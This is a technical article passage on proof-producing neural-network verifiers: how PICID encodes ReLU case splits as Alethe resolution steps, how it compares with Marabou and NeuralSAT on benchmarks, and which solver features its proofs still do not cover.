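### ReLUs and case splits as logical steps

PICID writes each ReLU constraint as an if-then-else formula. For the first ReLU, the formula is "if b1 ≥ 0 then b1 = f1, else f1 ≤ 0". The "else" part and the bound f1 ≥ 0 together make f1 equal to 0. Alethe already has rules for splitting such a formula into clauses, so Carcara needs no special rule for ReLUs.

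The statement b1 ≥ 0 stands for "v1 is active". Its negation is b1 < 0, whereas Marabou's inactive phase also allows b1 = 0. The difference doesn't affect the proof, because b1 < 0 implies b1 ≤ 0, the bound Marabou uses.

The main steps of the three-input proof are as follows, with the assumptions already removed from the arithmetic clauses.

| Step | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 ≥ 0 or f1 ≤ 0 | definition of the first ReLU |
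| 2 | not (b1 ≥ 0) or b1 = f1 | definition of the first ReLU |
| 3 | not (b1 ≥ 0) or a1 ≤ 0 | step 2 and equation 4 |
| 4 | not (a1 ≤ 0) | la_generic with w = [1 −1 −1 −1 1] |
| 5 | not (b1 ≥ 0) | resolution of steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | not (f1 ≤ 0) | la_generic with w = [0 0 −1 0 0] |
| 7 | b1 ≥ 0 | resolution of steps 1 and 6 |
| 8 | empty clause | resolution of steps 5 and 7 |

Step 5 is the learned clause "v1 is inactive", and step 7 is "v1 is active". Marabou's proof tree would have a case split here with two leaves, and the checker would have to confirm that the leaves cover both phases of the same ReLU. In Alethe, the resolution in step 8 performs this check automatically, because it works only if one clause contains a statement and the other contains its negation. The earlier false proof, whose two leaves belong to different ReLUs, would never reach the empty clause.

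Larger trees work the same way, with each leaf giving a clause and resolution removing the phase variables one at a time. CaDiCaL can produce a proof of its own reasoning, which supplies the resolution steps for the clauses it derives from Marabou's clauses. A resolution step doesn't have to name the statement it removes. Carcara can find it, and SMITE's manual describes a command that adds the missing names to the proof.

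Lemmas also become ordinary steps. In this example, the proof first applies la_generic to equation 2, i2 ≥ 0 and i3 ≥ 0 to prove b2 ≥ 0. With the definition of the second ReLU, this gives f2 = b2, which is combined with equation 5 to derive the lemma a2 ≤ 0. The paper's complete listing has 17 steps after the assumptions and uses only four rules: resolution, la_generic and two rules for if-then-else.

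A delegated leaf, whose vector failed the solver's own test, becomes a step with the rule "hole". The step still contains a clause that the rest of the proof can use. Without a valid vector to trace, PICID cannot shorten this clause, so the safe choice is to negate every decision in the branch. Since cvc5 also produces Alethe proofs, its proof of the clause could in principle replace the hole without a change of format.

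Carcara can also extract a single step and the steps it depends on, which helps a user inspect a suspicious part of a large proof.

### Combining proofs from parallel workers

PICID can divide a query among several workers, a method the paper calls split-and-conquer. Each worker searches its own subquery and produces a fragment of the proof. PICID then joins the fragments into a single Alethe proof.

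Suppose two splits divide a query among four workers, one for each combination of phases of v1 and v2. If all four subqueries are UNSAT, the fragments can end with these clauses:

- v1 is inactive or v2 is inactive
- v1 is inactive or v2 is active
- v1 is active or v2 is inactive
- v1 is active or v2 is active

Resolving the top two clauses on v2 gives "v1 is inactive", and resolving the bottom two gives "v1 is active". Resolving these two results gives the empty clause. If a worker's refutations never use the decision on v2, its fragment can end with a shorter clause, such as "v1 is inactive". The proof then no longer needs the fragment from the other worker with v1 active.

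The workers do not share clauses during the search, so several may prove the same fact separately. Isac and colleagues suspect that this repetition makes the combined proofs slower to check, and they plan to let workers exchange clauses along with their proofs.

### Is PICID faster than Marabou?

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with Marabou on the ACAS Xu, CERSYVE and SafeNLP benchmarks mentioned earlier, and on a fourth, MNIST-FC. MNIST-FC tests whether small changes to an image of a handwritten digit can change its classification, using networks with 512 or 1,024 ReLUs. Each original property is violated if any of nine conditions holds. PICID cannot yet handle "or" in a query, so Isac and colleagues split each property into nine queries, for a total of 540.

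Every solver had 32 gigabytes of memory. The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST-FC and 30 minutes for the other two. Parallel PICID used 16 cores. The times in the table are averages over the UNSAT queries that all the tested methods solved.

| | ACAS Xu | CERSYVE | SafeNLP | MNIST-FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 180 | 20 | 1,080 | 540 |
| UNSAT answers, Marabou with its own proofs | 87 | 8 | 209 | 165 |
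| UNSAT answers, Marabou writing Alethe | 82 | 7 | 202 | 165 |
| UNSAT answers, PICID | 95 | 8 | 246 | 209 |
| UNSAT answers, parallel PICID | 110 | 10 | 263 | 215 |
| Solving time, Marabou with its own proofs | 366 s | 104 s | 60 s | 290 s |
| Solving time, Marabou writing Alethe | 522 s | 174 s | 94 s | 343 s |
| Solving time, PICID | 226 s | 64 s | 19 s | 75 s |
| Solving time, parallel PICID | 128 s | 30 s | 9 s | 50 s |

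Writing proofs in the Alethe format slowed Marabou by a factor of 1.18 to 1.6 on UNSAT queries, according to the paper, although the CERSYVE averages give a factor of nearly 1.7. Isac and colleagues attribute the slowdown to writing the files and computing the multipliers for the bounds.

PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as the version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs, and 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast as the version that writes proofs in Marabou's native format. Clause learning and the other changes therefore saved more time than the new format added. PICID also found more UNSAT answers on every benchmark except CERSYVE, where it matched the native-format version. An earlier version of the paper gives slightly different counts, such as 98 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu instead of 95.

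The single-core ACAS Xu totals are lower than Marabou's best result in the minimisation experiments, which allowed five hours per query instead of 90 minutes.

The results for SAT queries were mixed. PICID found 620 SAT answers on SafeNLP, compared with 578 for Marabou writing Alethe, but 25 on MNIST-FC, compared with 36. It also took about one and a half times as long on the MNIST-FC queries that all methods solved. A clause can rule out parts of the search that contain no counterexample, but how quickly a solver finds a counterexample can still depend on the order in which it tries the phases.

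With 16 cores, PICID was only 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast on the shared UNSAT queries, though it also solved harder queries that the single-core version did not finish. On ACAS Xu, the parallel version was slower once proof checking was included. It averaged 128 seconds to solve a query and 288 to check the proof, or 416 in total, compared with 226 and 114, or 340 in total, for the single-core version. On the other three benchmarks, the parallel version was still faster overall.

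Carcara can use several cores, but SMITE notes that Carcara reads the proof file on only one, and that this is often the bottleneck.

### How many proofs were valid?

The table adds up Carcara's results over the four benchmarks.

| | Marabou writing Alethe | PICID | Parallel PICID |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT answers | 456 | 558 | 598 |
| Valid proofs | 400 | 500 | 527 |
| Proofs with holes | 2 | 2 | 3 |
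| Rejected proofs | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Checker ran out of time or memory | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| No proof produced | 54 | 54 | 54 |

More than 99% of the proofs that PICID produced were valid. But 54 of its UNSAT answers had no proof because Marabou's preprocessing had already settled those queries, so only about 90% of its UNSAT answers had a valid proof. For parallel PICID, the figure was 88%, partly because 11 ACAS Xu proofs and one SafeNLP proof were too large for Carcara to finish checking, even with 64 GB of memory.

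Every proof that Carcara finished checking on SafeNLP, MNIST-FC and ACAS Xu was valid, except the ACAS Xu proof mentioned earlier, which had an unproved step.

Proof production was much less reliable on CERSYVE, although its networks are small. Of PICID's eight UNSAT answers, five had valid proofs, one had a proof with holes, and Carcara rejected the proofs of the other two. Only PICID answered UNSAT on those two queries, so no other solver's result supports its answers. A rejected proof, like a failed leaf, does not by itself show that the answer is wrong.

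The query that PICID wrongly reported as UNSAT was also in CERSYVE. Its proof had holes at the suspect steps, so Carcara classified it as holey, and a user who accepted only valid proofs would not have relied on the answer.

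## Which solver features do the proofs still not cover?

Proofs do not cover preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts, so 54 of PICID's UNSAT answers had no proof. The solver leaves most other uncovered features off when a user asks for proofs. Its answers then have proofs, but it takes longer to reach an answer and runs out of time more often.

Nobody seems to have published a full list of what Marabou's proof mode disables. Wu and colleagues write that the mode works with only some of Marabou 2.0's features, and they give parallel solving as an example of a missing one. It was still missing in July 2026, according to Isac's tutorial slides, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (2026). Isac also describes the online Python documentation as outdated. The table combines what the papers and slides report.

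| Feature | Marabou's own proofs | PICID's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | runs without a proof | runs without a proof |
| Symbolic bound propagation | not covered | not covered |
| External linear and mixed-integer solvers | not covered | not covered |
| Parallel solving | not covered | covered |
| Properties with "or" | covered | user must split them |
| Max-pooling, leaky ReLU, absolute value, sign | covered | not covered |
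| Rounding and clipping | not covered | not covered |
| Sigmoid, tanh, softmax, products of variables | not covered | not covered |

### Preprocessing

Marabou's preprocessor simplifies the query before the search begins. It repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints, including the ReLUs. If this fixes the phase of a ReLU, the preprocessor replaces that ReLU with a linear constraint. It also merges variables that are always equal and removes constant variables.

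These preprocessing steps would solve the running example, because bound propagation alone fixes the phase of both ReLUs and contradicts f2 ≥ 0.25. A solver that used them would return UNSAT before starting a proof.

The existing tools could justify the bound propagation, using a vector for each linear step and a lemma for each step that relies on a ReLU. Removing variables is harder to justify because it changes the matrix A. In the running example, f2 and y are always equal, so the preprocessor can replace them with one variable and drop the equation f2 − y = 0. A vector for the simplified query is then one entry too short for the original matrix, so a checker that has only the original query cannot use it.

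When preprocessing does not settle a query, the proof covers only the simplified query. The checker treats the bounds that the preprocessor tightened as ground bounds and accepts them without justification. If the preprocessor wrongly lowers an upper bound, the solver could produce a valid proof for the simplified query and miss a counterexample in the original.

A solver that writes Alethe proofs could start from the original query and derive each simplified constraint as a proof step. In the PICID paper, Isac and colleagues leave this for future work and note that proving preprocessing steps was also a known challenge for SMT solvers.

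Of the 54 answers without proofs, 46 were for SafeNLP, where they made up 19% of PICID's UNSAT answers. The other eight were for MNIST-FC. The missing proofs would probably be short, since the preprocessor makes no case splits.

### Symbolic bound propagation

Interval propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so it loses track of how neurons depend on one another. Symbolic propagation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the neurons in earlier layers, then substitutes these functions layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. Terms that depend on the same input can cancel, which often gives much tighter bounds.

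Wu and colleagues list seven bound analyses in the part of Marabou that works on the whole network. The default is a symbolic method called DeepPoly or CROWN, which Marabou runs at every new search state. The tighter bounds it gives the search can fix ReLU phases or refute a branch at once. Neither the 2022 experiments of Isac and colleagues nor PICID used symbolic methods. The PICID paper calls these methods "intrinsically complex to prove" and says PICID does not scale as well as the leading verifiers because it lacks them.

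A single ReLU is enough to see which part is missing. Let b lie in [−2, 2], let f = ReLU(b), and let y = 2·f − b, which equals the absolute value of b. The true range of y is [0, 2]. Interval propagation gives only [−2, 6], because it treats f and b as unrelated. In the later encoding there are two equations:

1. 2·f − b − y = 0
2. f − b − a = 0

A weighted sum of the equations can prove the correct lower bound. The vector [1 −1] subtracts the second equation from the first and gives f + a − y = 0. Both f and a are nonnegative, so y ≥ 0. This works because the linear constraints already include the lower side of the ReLU's linear relaxation, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b.

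For the upper bound, a symbolic method uses the straight line between the ends of the ReLU's graph, (−2, 0) and (2, 2). The graph never rises above this line, so

f ≤ ½·b + 1

Substituting 2·f ≤ b + 2 into y = 2·f − b gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. No vector can prove this bound, because the values b = −2, f = 2, a = 4 and y = 6 satisfy both equations and all the bounds. The five original ReLU rules don't help either, since the tightest upper bound they can derive for f is 2.

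The checker would need a sixth rule. Write L for the lower bound of b and U for its upper bound, with L negative and U positive. The rule would be

(U − L)·f ≤ U·(b − L)

The rule is sound in both phases. If the ReLU is inactive, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0, because b ≥ L. If it is active, then f = b, and the right side exceeds the left by −L·(U − b), which is at least 0 because b ≤ U. The rule also needs no division in this form.

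Once the checker accepts the line, the rest of the proof is again a weighted sum of equations. The solver can add a variable c with lower bound 0, a variable k fixed at 1, and a third equation, k + ½·b − f − c = 0. Weighting the three equations by [1 0 2] then gives 2·k − 2·c − y = 0. Since k = 1 and c ≥ 0, y ≤ 2.

The new rule does not fit the existing lemmas well because it derives an inequality between two variables, while a lemma derives a bound on one. Storing the inequality requires another equation, so every later vector needs another entry. The encoding includes the equation for a from the start, but it could not do the same here because the inequality's coefficients change whenever the bounds of b change. If b ≥ −2 tightens to b ≥ −1, for example, the inequality becomes f ≤ ⅔·b + ⅔.

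Rounding also causes a problem with that line, because floating point cannot represent ⅔ exactly. If the solver rounds both numbers down, the line passes slightly below the point (2, 2), and the inequality is false there. It would have to round upwards or use exact fractions.

PICID's format could express a proof of the line f ≤ ½·b + 1 for −2 ≤ b ≤ 2 without a new rule. When b ≥ 0, the definition of the ReLU gives f = b, and the inequality follows from b ≤ 2. Otherwise the definition gives f ≤ 0, and the inequality follows from b ≥ −2. Each case takes one arithmetic step, and resolution joins the two. The harder problem is the number of lines to justify. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and the average proof from 2022 had about 13,000 leaves, so justifying a new line for every ReLU at every leaf would mean nearly 4 million lines. Dependency analysis could remove those that no refutation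 uses.

The lines can also avoid many case splits. Suppose a network adds up ten copies of y, each with its own input, and the query is whether the sum can reach 21. The true maximum is 20, and with ten lines a single vector proves that the query is UNSAT. Without the lines, the linear constraints let every undecided neuron contribute up to 6. The five original rules can then complete the proof only when nine of the ten phases are fixed, so the proof tree needs 2⁹ = 512 leaves.

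Another approach is to prove a bound method correct once, instead of justifying its results in every query. Isac and colleagues cite work that does this for verifiers written in a special-purpose language. Such a proof covers the method as written in that language, while a proof for each query covers what the solver computed, including any rounding errors.

### Proving the property on a smaller network

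Some verifiers gain speed by replacing the network with a smaller, abstract one, but current proof-producing verifiers do not support this technique. The abstract network must allow every output that the original can produce, and may allow more, so if it has no bad output, neither does the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a way to add this technique to proof-producing verifiers.

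The proof has two parts, one for the property on the abstract network and one for the soundness of the abstraction. Soundness here means that an UNSAT answer for the abstract network carries over to the original, so the two parts together prove that the original query is UNSAT. The procedure works as follows:

1. Build an abstract network.
2. Ask a verifier whether the abstract network has a bad output. This verifier does not have to produce proofs.
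3. If it finds a bad output, run the same input through the original network. If the original output is also bad, the answer is SAT. Otherwise, make the abstract network larger and more precise, and return to step 2.
4. If it finds none, produce both parts of the proof. If either attempt fails, refine the abstract network and return to step 2.

So the solver spends no time on proofs for abstract networks that turn out to be too coarse, and it can use its fastest methods in step 2. Step 4 still needs a proof-producing verifier, but for a smaller network.

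The paper builds its abstract networks with CORA, a verification toolbox that shares its name with the benchmark mentioned earlier. CORA merges neurons whose outputs have similar bounds. In the paper's example, three of five hidden neurons have outputs in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] for every permitted input. Their weights into the output neuron are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute

1·0 + 1·0 − 5·[0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45]

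The abstract network drops all three neurons and gives the output neuron a bias that can take any value in this interval. For every permitted input, the neurons' real contribution lies in the interval, so the real output is one of the abstract network's possible outputs.

Marabou can represent the uncertain bias as an extra input variable p, bounded between −0.55 and −0.45 and added directly to the output neuron. (The paper's encoding uses −0.05 and 0.45 here, which are its bounds for the whole output.) The result is an ordinary query with one more variable, so the existing vectors, lemmas and case splits are enough to prove it.

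Proving the abstraction sound requires a new rule for each merging step. The checker receives the original query and the abstract network. It confirms that the remaining weights match the originals, recomputes the intervals for the dropped neurons, and compares them with the new biases. It doesn't have to determine which neurons to merge, and it can use exact arithmetic. The work grows with the size of the network rather than with the number of case splits.

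The paper gives the rules and a worked example but leaves implementation and evaluation for later, so it reports no proof sizes or running times. Proofs seem likely to be smaller when a coarse abstraction is enough. If the verifier keeps finding bad outputs that the original network cannot produce, each refinement makes the abstract network larger, which could undo much of the reduction in proof size.

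### External solvers and other search procedures

Some of Marabou's bound analyses pass linear problems to Gurobi, and its default search procedure, DeepSoI, can do so too. A separate mode runs preprocessing and bound analysis, then gives Gurobi the whole query as a mixed-integer problem, in which a binary variable can represent each ReLU's phase. Wu and colleagues included this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search each do well on some queries that are hard for the other.

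The proof vectors come from Marabou's own simplex engine, so when Gurobi solves the linear problem instead, Marabou has no vectors to store. If the problem is purely linear, Marabou could fix this by translating Gurobi's infeasibility certificate into a Farkas vector. But if the problem includes relaxation lines like the one above, the proof must also justify those lines.

A mixed-integer solver is harder to cover because it makes its own case splits, and a proof would have to record every one. The solver usually also adds cutting planes, each of which the proof would have to justify. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that remove fractional solutions but keep every solution in which the restricted variables are 0 or 1.

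DeepSoI itself seems easier to support. Marabou can test any solution DeepSoI finds, and a bad choice of split can only slow the search, so only a contradiction in the linear constraints needs a proof. Wu and colleagues do not say whether DeepSoI stays on in proof mode.

Parallel solving is in a similar position. In one of Marabou's two parallel modes, every worker tries the whole query with a different random seed, so a proof from any worker that finished would be enough. In the other, each worker gets a different part of the query. By default, Marabou divides the input region if the network has at most ten inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and otherwise divides the query by activation phases. A proof then has to show that the parts cover the whole query. PICID uses resolution to show this when the query is divided by phases.

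### Other functions and properties with "or"

Wu and colleagues list twelve kinds of nonlinear constraint that Marabou 2.0 accepts, but it can produce proofs for only six of them: ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign and "or". The 2022 paper had mentioned absolute value and sign only as possible extensions.

Two of the other six, rounding and clipping, are also piecewise linear. Clipping replaces values below a lower limit or above an upper limit with that limit, so it has three phases. Rounding has one phase for each whole number in its range. Marabou already handles both by case splits, and a proof could in principle use the same splits. Until someone adds proof rules for them, proofs do not cover queries that need these two functions to represent quantised networks, which use whole-number arithmetic to run on small devices.

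PICID uses one true-or-false variable per neuron. That would also be enough to represent the two phases of a leaky ReLU or an absolute value, but a maximum over four inputs needs more than one variable.

Marabou can handle the curved functions sigmoid and tanh by repeated linear approximation. It first solves a query with straight lines bounding the curve. If the solution does not lie on the curve, Marabou adds lines that exclude it and solves again. A proof would have to justify each new line, and checking that justification involves values of the exponential function, which an exact checker cannot write as fractions.

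A proof checker that uses only fractions could still prove bounds on activation functions such as the sigmoid. Suppose f = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) and b ≤ 1. The checker can establish that e < 2.72, so e^(−b) ≥ e^(−1) > 0.36 and f < 1/1.36 < 0.74. Such a rule could support many UNSAT proofs, as long as the property does not depend on the last digits of f.

PICID writes queries in linear real arithmetic, which has no exponential function and cannot multiply two variables. It would need a richer logic to express softmax or the attention layers of standard transformers. Isac and colleagues plan to add proofs for approximate bounding methods first, as a step toward supporting nonlinear functions.

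Properties with "or" are common in image classification. If a network should recognise a digit as a 7, the solver checks whether the score for 0, or for 1, or for any of the seven other wrong digits can be at least as high as the score for 7. Marabou's own proofs can split on such a constraint.

With PICID, each of the nine queries has its own proof, but no checked proof combines them. If the script that wrote the queries had left out one digit, every proof could be valid even though the property was false. Alethe could easily combine the proofs. Each would end with a clause that negates its alternative, and resolving these nine clauses with the original "or" would give the empty clause.

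Splitting also affects how to read the MNIST-FC results. The 540 queries come from 60 properties, and a property is proved only if all nine of its queries are. PICID's 201 valid single-core proofs can therefore cover at most 22 properties. Isac and colleagues split the CORA queries in the same way for the proof-minimisation experiments, where the aim was to get more queries and make each one easier.

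### What do the gaps cost?

NeuralSAT uses the kind of fast, approximate bounding methods that PICID leaves out, and also produces proofs. Isac and colleagues compared the two on the 180 ACAS Xu queries, the only benchmark for which they could generate NeuralSAT proofs. The last two rows give averages over the UNSAT queries that all the tested tools solved.

| | PICID | Parallel PICID | NeuralSAT |
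|---|---|---|---|
| SAT answers | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| UNSAT answers | 95 | 110 | 135 |
| Valid proofs | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| Proofs with holes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checker ran out of time or memory | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| No proof produced | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Solving time | 226 s | 128 s | 49 s |
| Checking time | 114 s | 288 s | 731 s |

NeuralSAT answered every query, while PICID left 43 unanswered on a single core and 25 when run in parallel. The experiments ran on CPUs, but NeuralSAT can also use a GPU, so its lead in solving could be larger with one.

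The order reverses when only answers with a checked proof count. Only 43% of NeuralSAT's UNSAT answers had one, compared with 99% for single-core PICID. On the shared queries, solving and checking together took an average of 780 seconds with NeuralSAT and 340 with PICID. Isac and colleagues do not explain why 55 of NeuralSAT's answers had no proof, so the cause may be a technical problem rather than a limit of the method.

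The difference in checking time comes largely from how much detail each proof contains. A PICID proof includes the multipliers for every contradiction, so its checker only has to multiply and add. NeuralSAT's more compact proofs leave out such details, so its checker repeatedly calls a mixed-integer solver to establish the contradictions.

NeuralSAT can use symbolic bounds without explaining them in the proof. The proof can omit the relaxation lines used to refute a branch because the checker's solver finds its own refutation. That solver may have to search, in which case it does some of the work during checking that NeuralSAT avoided while solving.

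Carcara checks proofs with exact arithmetic, but NeuralSAT's checker relies on a mixed-integer solver that uses floating point, so it can make the same kind of rounding errors as the verifier. NeuralSAT's 58 valid proofs are therefore weaker evidence than 58 proofs checked by Carcara would be.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of any one missing feature, because the two programs differ in many other ways. Results from VNN-COMP 2023, where tools did not have to produce proofs, suggest that Marabou's disabled features matter. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou solved 594 instances there and NeuralSAT solved 452, although both tools and the set of queries have changed since.
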